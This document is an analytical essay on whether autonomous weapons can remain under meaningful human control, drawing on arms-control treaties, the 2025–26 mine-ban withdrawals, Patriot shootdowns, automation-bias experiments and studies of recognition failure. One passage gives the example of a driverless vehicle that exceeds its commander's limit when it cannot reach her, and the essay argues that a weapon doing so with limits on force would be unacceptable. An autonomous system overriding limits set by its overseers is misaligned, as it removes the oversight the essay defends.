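The CCW's parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Permanent blindness means an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes. The ban does not cover incidental blinding by other military lasers, including those that armies use against optical equipment. The protocol goes by what the designers intended, so it could forbid one laser and allow another that does equal damage to an eye.

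The ICRC ranks this treaty among the most successful weapons treaties, along with the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets. It attributes the success to timing, since states acted before armies had fielded the weapons and full compliance was possible from the start. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an early limit on autonomous weapons. But it may also mean that states most readily give up weapons they do not yet rely on, and armed forces have relied on some autonomous weapons for decades.

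The protocol is a weak precedent on human control, because states banned blinding lasers for the injury they cause. A soldier using one can pick his victim, choose the moment and produce exactly the injury he intends.

A distinction based on design purpose would also work poorly for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer might build a munition for an operator to direct, and a later software change might let it select targets on its own. The expert group chair's definition avoids this problem because it is based on what a system can do.

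### Mines, from conditions to a ban

Before most states renounced anti-personnel mines, states tried to make mines acceptable by setting technical standards. They did this in Amended Protocol II, the CCW's tightened mine rules of 1996. Its strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that disables it, for instance when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms must be in a marked area that military personnel monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out.

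These rules depend on how users organise their operations as well as on engineering. They shorten the time a mine can act without its user, and they keep people away from it. In principle, this answers much of the objection that whoever lays a mine has no control over whom it kills.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, followed. It forbids its parties ever to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves on schedule. A state that trusted the 1996 figures could fairly object that the ban covers mines that are dangerous for only a few weeks as well as those that remain dangerous for decades. But a ban that exempted some mines would have depended on measuring failure rates in the field and maintaining fences during a war.

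The convention's two main exclusions indicate that the absence of a human decision was part of the case against anti-personnel mines, but not sufficient by itself. The convention does not cover mines that a soldier sets off on command, so an identical explosive charge can be lawful if a person decides when it explodes. This suggests that states objected to the absence of a human decision. But the convention also does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which are just as unattended and automatic, so it also mattered that the victims of anti-personnel mines were people on foot. The states that joined the ban did not have to show that no arrangement could ever make a minefield safe. They only had to conclude that the existing restrictions did not protect civilians.

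### Cluster munitions and the value of counting

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, but article 2(2)(c) excludes some of them from the definition. To escape the ban a munition must meet all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
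- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The 2008 convention sets its limits to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The cutoff between nine and ten submunitions does not separate safe weapons from unsafe ones, but an inspector can check numerical limits by counting and weighing. Van Diggelen and colleagues are surely right that nobody can find human control by taking a weapon apart, but the convention's drafters relied on features that can be found that way and are associated with less harm. The 1996 mine rules set a permitted failure rate, which has to be established by testing, whereas the 2008 convention requires the mechanisms themselves and sets no rate.

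This treaty is a good model for a line that states can verify, but it is not evidence that autonomy as such is unacceptable. One of its conditions for exempting a weapon from the ban is that each submunition be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and the submunitions that meet this condition carry sensors. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they descend and fire at a vehicle they detect. The ICRC lists such sensor-fused munitions among existing autonomous weapons. The drafters were comparing them with the usual alternative, which was to saturate the whole area with bomblets, and on that comparison autonomy reduces harm. They did not consider whether the person who fires the shell has enough control over which vehicle it hits.

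### The withdrawals from the mine ban

No state had left the Ottawa Convention until 2025, when five gave notice within two months, all citing the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties in December 2025, after the six months' notice the convention requires. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, which an article on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, describes as unprecedented.

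Poland's government argued that humanitarian restrictions left it at a dangerous disadvantage against an enemy that ignored them. A senior member of its parliament's defence commission told reporters that in any war there would be anti-personnel mines on Polish soil, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian. This argument is based on military need and does not claim that armies have learned to control mines better, so it does not weaken the original case against them. The ReliefWeb article questions even the need, and suggests that the withdrawals were more a display of resolve than a useful addition to these countries' defences.

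The new stocks may be large. According to the latest *Landmine Monitor*, the mine-ban campaign's annual survey, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028 (cited in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Ukraine, still a party to the treaty, has been making and using such mines, according to the same survey. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, and a state at war cannot withdraw from it either.

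Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The National attributes the rise mainly to new mines in Myanmar and to refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria. Neither country had joined the ban, so the figure does not measure the harm caused by countries withdrawing from it.

The withdrawals show that states can abandon a categorical limit, and that they do so where military demand for the weapon is strongest. All five states that withdrew border Russia or its ally Belarus. But the withdrawals damaged the treaty less than the attention they received suggests. It had 166 parties before them and, after Lebanon joined, has 162. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed.

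Leaving the ban was also slow and public. Each government had to notify the United Nations and wait six months, and in December 2025 the remaining parties met and recorded their "regret". American policy on mines, which no treaty ban constrains, changed far more easily. In 2022 the Biden administration had restricted where American forces could use them. According to Abramson, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded that policy in a memo of 2 December 2025, which became public when the *Washington Post* reported it on 19 December. His directive removed the geographic limits and let senior commanders decide where and when to use mines that deactivate themselves. A national policy is weaker than a treaty, so the comparison is weaker evidence about restrictions that states have agreed with one another. The five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to Amended Protocol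 II and must still follow its rules on fencing, monitoring and self-destruction.

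## Whether commanders, procedures and supervision can supply the control a weapon lacks

Amended Protocol II requires fences and patrols around some minefields, based on the idea that people can make up for a weapon's shortcomings by organising its use well. Some lawyers and military researchers go further and hold that human control lies in the military process as a whole, not only in the weapon or the person who fires it. If they are right, very few technologies could rule out sufficient control in every setting, because an army can nearly always improve its process.

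### A pilot who never sees the target

Merel Ekelhof developed this view after observing exercises and talking to more than 50 people who work on military targeting. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in an attack. Her 2018 post on an ICRC blog, *Autonomous weapons*, works through an example that contains no autonomous weapon.

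An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, with satellite-guided bombs that fly to fixed coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which weapons to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer indicates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or considers whether the attack is lawful.

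The organisation Article 36 has said that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. Whether the pilot fits that description is debatable, but Ekelhof thinks this is probably the wrong question. In her view, control is distributed among the people who set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons, so we should ask whether the organisation controls its critical decisions.

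Combined with a related argument by Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, her case relies on four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

- The person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges that the attack is right.
- Other people can make the decisions that matter, such as what to attack and how much civilian harm to accept, earlier in the process.
- Software can carry out those decisions, provided that it reliably does what people intended.
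- People keep their ability to judge while they work with machines.

The F-16 example strongly supports the idea that control need not lie with whoever pulls the trigger. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because somebody among the many people involved chose that compound and estimated the harm to people near it. When a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley, nobody in the process has chosen the vehicle it will strike.

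A defender of Ekelhof could reply that planners work with old information too. A family might move into the compound after the lawyers have approved the attack, and the pilot would not see them through the cloud. Ordinary bombing therefore already involves some of the ignorance that critics object to in autonomous weapons, although the planners at least know which compound to keep watching.

The process has also changed since Ekelhof described it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that American units with the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. In the American war against Iran, the same software reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Twenty people can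 still exercise control, but each of them depends on software for work that colleagues once did, so the effect of machines on human judgement now matters throughout the process.

### From control to command

In a post on the same ICRC blog, McFarland (2018) argued that an autonomous weapon does not take decisions away from people, because people wrote the software that determines its behaviour. An army that uses one replaces a decision made during the attack with a decision process that people specified beforehand. He concluded that autonomous control is a form of human control, even when no one can watch or intervene.

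Taken alone, this argument would imply that people control even a weapon that attacks erratically, because people wrote its software, and every mine that has killed a farmer, because people designed it. McFarland avoids this result by requiring more for control to be "meaningful". People must take whatever measures are needed to ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and every legal and ethical constraint, and they may use autonomous weapons only to the extent that they can *show* that the weapons operate this way. He does not require a person in or on the loop, but the technology does have to meet this condition. If there were no conditions under which people could show that a weapon behaved acceptably, his standard would prohibit its use.

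The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a similar view. On this view, human control is all the structures people create to manage war, and a weapon that does not fit the rules is impermissible. So one can hold that control lies in the organisation and still reject some weapons.

McFarland's argument leaves a practical problem, because the programmer who knows the rule the weapon follows has never seen the place where it will be used, and the commander who knows the place may not understand the rule. Somebody has to combine what they know before launch, which is harder if the weapon learns. Replying to a reader, McFarland accepted that developers would have to restrict what such a weapon could learn and verify the result. He left open whether they would need to anticipate every change in its behaviour or only guarantee that it stayed within limits.

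Others would replace the term "control" with "meaningful human command". Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows from medicine, where patients can record in advance how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Commanders would have time to deliberate and write similar directives for autonomous systems after working with them in simulations and exercises. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on mission command, a practice of Prussian origin in which a leader states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that makes autonomy useful.

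Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves when she hears of it partway through. They regard the vehicle's action as the initiative one would expect of a good human subordinate.

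That seems right for an ambulance. But if the vehicle were a weapon and the limit concerned how many civilians may be near a target, the weapon would exceed its commander's limit when she could not be reached, and her later approval could not undo the strike. Designers could avoid this by making limits on force absolute and letting the weapon exceed only lesser ones, such as limits on travel time. That would be a sensible design, but it would be acceptable because the weapon kept to the limits on force, which is what advocates of control wanted.

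Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some respects. They aim to shape a machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict everything it will do, which they say may be impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that a commander must be able to judge in advance whether every strike is lawful. Human subordinates are unpredictable too, but they have their own legal duties, and they can refuse an order or be tried for obeying an unlawful one.

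### What the system does to the people in it

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that technology changes the people who use it. She does not dispute that people make many decisions in military organisations, but she thinks these weapons gradually remove people's scope to act as moral agents, and she gives three reasons.

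One reason is psychological. People reason deliberately about new or important matters and automatically about routine ones. They tend to reason automatically when using computers, which leads them to ignore doubt and missing evidence. Another reason is that software can process only what someone has turned into data. It can learn to recognise a chair or a cat, but it is much less reliable with relations such as friendship and enmity. Her remaining reason is that guns such as the Phalanx respond within seconds, which leaves an operator little chance to step in.

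The two sides therefore disagree about whether people keep their ability to judge while they work with machines. Ekelhof, McFarland and the advocates of command must assume that they do, because a decision made earlier or elsewhere supplies control only if the person who made it was really judging. On Schwarz's view, adding more people may not help, because they may also defer to the machine.

Schwarz's argument from speed applies to a supervisor who is supposed to approve each shot, but much less to a ship's captain who has had hours to decide whether to switch on the gun. Her argument from data is harder to answer with better procedures, since no later review can restore something that never entered the system. She concedes that training and experience might overcome the tendency to defer, but doubts that people can form an adequate mental picture of how an AI system works. She is writing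 mainly about moral responsibility, and accepts that "meaningful human control" may still be useful in drafting law.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.

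Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, summarised the British inquiry for Parliament. The inquiry found that the immediate cause was the battery misidentifying the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may fire. Several other factors contributed, including a failure of the equipment on the Tornado that should have identified it as friendly.

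The weapon operated with a crew, rules for the crew and a separate safeguard on the aircraft. None of them prevented the error, and the rules may have made it harder to stop. Anyone who believed the aircraft was an anti-radiation missile had a strong reason to fire quickly, because such a missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar.

Two Patriot accidents that year killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in an automated decision aid and to which an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. Its sources include *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems. Ding (2024), who studied four cases of military software failure, does not dismiss human error but argues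 that earlier choices about software development by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk.

These explanations are compatible, and together they support Ekelhof's view that control is distributed, though they show that responsibility for the mistakes was distributed too. Some of the people best placed to prevent the deaths had done their work on the Patriot long before the war, and a crew in Kuwait could not redo it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published by the American advocacy group ARI, argues more generally that once a system is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight "are largely fixed". That is fair for what a screen displays or how quickly a weapon reacts, but too strong for everything else, since commanders can still decide where to place a battery, how to route friendly aircraft around it and when to let it fire.

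The Patriot shootdowns show that one operational structure failed to supply enough control over the weapon. They do not rule out that another structure could have done so, and armies can change rules, routes and training after an inquiry.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogue the automated and autonomous features of air-defence systems. They also examine the Patriot cases and three cases in which such systems shot down airliners: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in 2020. They treat the difficulties they find as "inherent to human-machine interaction" and, as their title suggests, think a person can be formally in control but have little real control.

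They chose their subject well, because governments often present air defence as the least worrying use of autonomy. But cases picked because they ended in disaster do not show how often crews correctly held their fire. "Inherent" is also a strong word for difficulties that might vary a good deal with training and design.

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding again stresses how the software was developed. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew trusted its system too little, the opposite of the Patriot battery's mistake. Teaching crews to doubt their equipment in response to the Patriot deaths might therefore prevent errors like the Patriot battery's but cause more like the Vincennes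 crew's.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it. Horowitz and Kahn studied both with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

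Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice attempts with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In each round, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing.

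Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it understates how often they changed their answers when the advice contradicted them. With AI advice, the participants who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answers over 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every practice round right.

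This is useful evidence that deference varies with knowledge and skill, so an organisation can influence it by choosing and training its staff. It is poor evidence of how often deference leads to mistakes, because the main analysis counts changes that followed correct advice together with those that followed incorrect advice. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures of aeroplanes, with nothing at stake.

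The newer study by Kahn and colleagues partly addresses this. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

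Both figures are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. So even among the cadets, about one piece of wrong advice in twelve led to an error that the person could have avoided by looking at the picture.

The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%, but these rates probably don't reflect widespread aversion to algorithms. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the rates seem to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

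The cadet study counts against the view that anyone who works with a machine inevitably defers to it, and it makes training look promising. It does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI, took the test three years later and had done much better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. The paper controls for several of these differences but says that it cannot prove the cause. It also cites a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, making a weapon more reliable may also make its supervisor less likely to notice the rare failure.

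The experiment has a further limit that matters more for autonomous weapons. Its analysis of errors leaves out the harder rounds, in which participants could not check the advice for themselves because the researchers had completely hidden one of the identifying features. The cadets' good results therefore come only from rounds in which they had independent information.

### Which deficits an organisation can repair

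An organisation can fix a shortage of people or attention. Suppose a group of weapons sends 30 alerts an hour and a supervisor needs four minutes to judge each one. That is 120 minutes of work per hour, so one supervisor would fall behind, but two could keep up if the alerts arrived evenly. The army could also launch fewer weapons. On long missions, as Devitt points out, people stop paying useful attention to a system that does almost nothing for hours. Shorter missions and changes of crew should help, and limits on area and time reduce the number of judgements people have to make.

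If each weapon struck 20 seconds after its alert, two hundred supervisors would do no better than two, because each would still need four minutes. Training may shorten that time. A fighter pilot relying entirely on sensors may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, yet an article in Just Security counts this as meaningful human control. But the pilot faces a narrow question and has prepared for it. Devitt, who is more optimistic about autonomy than Schwarz, accepts that training can speed up practised responses but not careful deliberation, so she wants commanders to deliberate beforehand.

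With a naval gun in open water, decisions made in advance can make up for the lack of time to deliberate during an attack, but over a town the facts behind those decisions may change before a munition strikes. Adding a supervisor who has 20 seconds to react then mostly hides the lack of control, because that person will be on record as overseeing the weapon and may be blamed if it kills the wrong people.

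Training, testing and better instructions can correct an operator's lack of understanding of a weapon if someone else knows how it behaves. If even the developers cannot explain or predict its behaviour, the organisation cannot teach operators what to expect, and requiring a certificate or an extra signature will not provide the missing knowledge.

Adding reviewers also helps only if they have something to check the advice against. Suppose two equally reliable cadets judge the same case independently, and each has a picture to compare with the advice. If each follows wrong advice 8.3% of the time, both will do so only about 0.7% of the time. But if they see only a symbol marked "hostile" on a screen, the second cadet has no basis for correcting the first, and the error rate may hardly fall.

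Naval guns show that a lack of time alone does not put a weapon beyond control in every setting. The harder cases are weapons whose users cannot know enough before launch and cannot obtain or use the missing information afterwards. Whether any technology puts its users in that position in every setting depends on its technical properties.

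## Technical properties said to defeat human control in any setting

Four properties could leave users without enough information or time to control a weapon, wherever they use it. The weapon's targeting may change after testing because it learns in use. Outside tested conditions, it may make recognition errors that nobody can predict or explain. Users may have no way to stop it, recall it or limit how long it stays active. It may also be one of many systems that interact faster than people can follow.

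Each property has a remedy, but some remedies work only by changing the weapon. An army that freezes the software of a learning weapon may gain enough control over the frozen version, but that version no longer learns, so freezing it does not show that people can control a weapon that does. Such a remedy is an argument for a rule against the property. If an army can instead keep the property and compensate for it through how it uses the weapon, the claim that no operational structure could supply enough control is false.

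### What a clean test record can show

Suppose that every trial of a weapon has the same chance p of a failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 times, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in all.

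How much testing is enough depends on how many chances the weapon will have to make a mistake. The earlier illustration compared a short search, with 10 observations of civilian vehicles, and a long one, with 48,000. If the true error rate were at the upper bound, these would be the expected numbers of wrongful engagements:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on error rate | Short search (10 observations) | Long search (48,000 observations) |
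|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 480 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 48 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 4.8 |

A few thousand error-free trials would do much to justify the short search, but even 30,000 would not rule out nearly five wrongful engagements in the long search.

The trials also have to represent real conditions. Testers learn little more from a thousand images of one parked lorry than from a handful. The ICRC wants any treaty to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

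If the weapon learns after testing, the bound no longer applies, because the weapon no longer runs the software that was tested. A new environment also invalidates the bound, because p depends on the mix of conditions. If a weapon errs once in a million times in the desert and once in ten times in snow, 30,000 desert trials without an error don't show how often it errs in snow. An enemy will also look for conditions the testers left out.

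### Targeting that changes after testing

A weapon that learns in use adjusts its own software after activation, based on what its sensors record. Suppose an enemy starts covering its tanks with netting. A learning munition might come to treat netting over a large, warm object as a sign of a tank. This would help it find tanks, but it would also mistake a farmer's netted trailer with the engine running for a tank. Nobody would have written or tested that rule. The commander would know the munition's target profile at launch, but not the profile it was using three hours later.

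This also complicates legal review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets. A munition that kept learning during flight would need a new review while still in the air, which no state could carry out.

The strongest remedy is to freeze the software before launch. An army can still record what its munitions encounter, retrain and test the software at home, and send out the new version. This keeps much of the benefit of learning, although the enemy's new netting works until the update arrives. But a frozen munition no longer learns in flight, so freezing removes the property said to defeat human control. Fixing the target profile while letting the weapon learn to navigate or save fuel also removes it.

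A weapon could learn during targeting and still be controlled if a fixed, tested recogniser had to accept every target first and the part that learns could only veto attacks. The tested recogniser would have allowed every strike, so the upper bound that testing put on the error rate per observation would still hold, provided that conditions matched the tests. McFarland discussed a guarantee that learning stays within limits, which seems to be enough for a weapon whose learning can only prevent attacks. But this design would not let the weapon learn to recognise new targets, which is probably what an army would most want from learning.

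If a weapon can learn to widen its own target profile during use, its users cannot know what it will attack. They can only contain it by limiting its area, fuel and number of shots. Anyone who thinks a crew does not control an erratic weapon merely by containing it, for example by releasing it over an empty sea, should conclude that such learning rules out control in any setting. Those who count containment as control need not accept this, but they would still have trouble finding a use for the weapon that was both safe and worthwhile.

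### Recognition errors outside tested conditions

Software can still misidentify targets after it is frozen. A neural network learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may not be the objects its developers meant it to recognise.

Shaya (2026), in the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can map the ground at night and in any weather. On a long-established set of images of ten military vehicles, a modern network named the right vehicle 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the remaining strip of ground. It still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

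A newer dataset contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several places. Shaya trained the network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time overall.

| Part of the image used | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
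| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A developer who tested the network only in familiar scenes would have seen it score 96.8% and had no warning that it would do far worse in new ones. In the new scenes, the network did better when the background was removed, so what it had learned about the ground was making it less accurate. Other networks did about as badly, with published results on the same test ranging from 12.9% to 33.6%. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images reached only 16.8%.

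Accuracy also depended on the radar's viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training images was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another experiment, the network had training images from the test angle for 30 vehicle types but not for the other ten. When the nearest training images of those ten were 45 degrees away, it identified them correctly 9.0% of the time, down from 22.4% when it had no images of any type from the test angle. It misclassified nearly nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 types with training images from that angle.

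Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the results record only the vehicle type the network output, not its confidence score. The network had to pick one of 40 types, whereas a weapon could have an "unknown" option. Confusing one civilian lorry with another is also a different mistake from confusing a lorry with a missile launcher, so these figures do not estimate the error rate of any weapon. They are good evidence that a high score in familiar conditions can be almost worthless elsewhere.

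Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied camouflage, which an enemy applies on purpose. They trained a detector on ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and scored it out of 100 on how well it located vehicles and named their types. On the types for which they found camouflaged examples, its score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. People could generally see the camouflaged vehicles clearly. The difficulty lay mostly in telling similar types apart.

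They then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Even drawing black bars across the training pictures raised the score to 62.6. The method worked less well for multispectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor and which the editing software at first reproduced poorly. The score for these covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a drop within the variation between runs. It rose to 79.8 only after the researchers adjusted the software using 14 real examples.

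Although the test used only 303 camouflaged pictures and one type of detector, it suggests that developers can fix much of this kind of failure, but only if they first know what to prepare for. Infrared sensors, which some loitering munitions use, pose similar difficulties because their images vary considerably with place, weather and time of day, according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026).

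The best structural remedy is to use the weapon only in conditions where it has proved reliable. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain, and *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection in changing seasons and weather, warns that performance outside it can fall substantially. For radar, Shaya proposes comparing the viewing angle with the nearest one in the training images for each vehicle type, and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. If the weapon could not reach an analyst, it could hold its fire.

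This remedy leaves the recogniser's faults in place and controls them by having people restrict when anything depends on it. It works for conditions that planners or sensors can measure, such as angle, season or distance from land, but less well for differences that nobody thought to measure. For example, an army would know that it had moved from a desert to a town, but not which walls and shadows would confuse the recogniser.

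Unexplained recognition errors therefore rule out sufficient human control in many settings, but not all. If a navy uses such a recogniser against warships far from any other shipping, there are far fewer things it could attack by mistake.

### A weapon that nobody can stop

Nobody can recall a bullet or an ordinary artillery shell, but this seldom troubles anyone because the flight is so short. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of an archer, whose control over an arrow depends partly on how long it takes to land and on what could change in the meantime, such as the wind. A weapon that nobody can stop is therefore a problem mainly if it also stays active for a long time.

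The longer a weapon stays active, the more likely it is to attack someone whom the law protects. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one would be 0.3% over 30 days, 31% over ten years and 84% over fifty years. A better recogniser would slow this growth, but the total would still approach certainty unless the daily chance fell towards zero. Over time, fences also fall down, maps are lost and the soldiers who laid the weapon leave. No commander could meet the ICRC's standard of foresight for a weapon that stays active indefinitely.

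Fences, patrols and clearance teams can control such a weapon for as long as somebody maintains them. A reliable timer or a battery that runs down is a stronger remedy, but a weapon with either no longer has the property in question. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon to allow a person to monitor it and deactivate it in time. It says that weapons without this capability would need an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them, and that such a mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. This is surely right, because a munition with a two-hour timer can still do a great deal of harm before the timer runs out.

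A stop button is less dependable than a timer because it usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the weapon is designed to shut down when the link fails, an enemy can disable it by jamming, so an army that expects heavy jamming has a reason to let it keep operating. People then can't stop the weapon while the link is jammed, and only the timer limits how long it stays dangerous.

This property is the strongest candidate for one that defeats human control in every setting. If a weapon's design does not allow a time limit, no operational structure can impose one. Even releasing the weapon over an empty sea does not contain it, because people will eventually enter the area.

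A critic could fairly reply that no machine lasts forever, since aircraft run out of fuel and most mines eventually corrode. "Never expires" then means lasting much longer than anyone can plan for, and a rule would have to set a time limit. The 1996 mine rules already set one for scattered anti-personnel mines.

### Many systems acting faster than people can follow

When many autonomous weapons operate together, their interactions can produce behaviour that nobody programmed into any of them. The ICRC calls this emergent behaviour and gives complex swarms as an example. Testing each weapon alone will not reveal these effects. Testing them together is difficult because ten systems form 45 pairs, a thousand form 499,500, and some behaviour may depend on larger combinations. A state also cannot test its weapons against software that an enemy has recently updated.

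Consider what might follow a single mistaken strike. Suppose that each strike provokes an average of r further strikes, as systems on both sides react to it. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the original mistake, is:

*total strikes = 1 / (1 − r)*

With r = 0.5 the total is 2, and with r = 0.9 it is 10. If r is 1 or more, only the ammunition available or someone intervening limits the expected total. At r = 1.2, with two seconds between waves of strikes, the wave one minute later is expected to contain about 237 strikes. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why speed matters more when systems interact. A supervisor who takes a minute to grasp what is happening to one munition may be too late to prevent one strike, but here the same delay may allow several hundred. A small error in estimating r can also greatly change the expected total, and r depends partly on the enemy.

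Armies can cap the total number of shots so that a cascade runs out of ammunition, or lower r by spacing their systems so widely that one rarely reacts to another. Both measures control the property without removing it, because the systems stay fast and connected. A compulsory pause before any system may return fire removes the speed. But an army can impose a pause only on its own weapons. If the enemy's systems don't wait, the army has a strong reason to drop the pause, so this remedy may last only if states agree on it.

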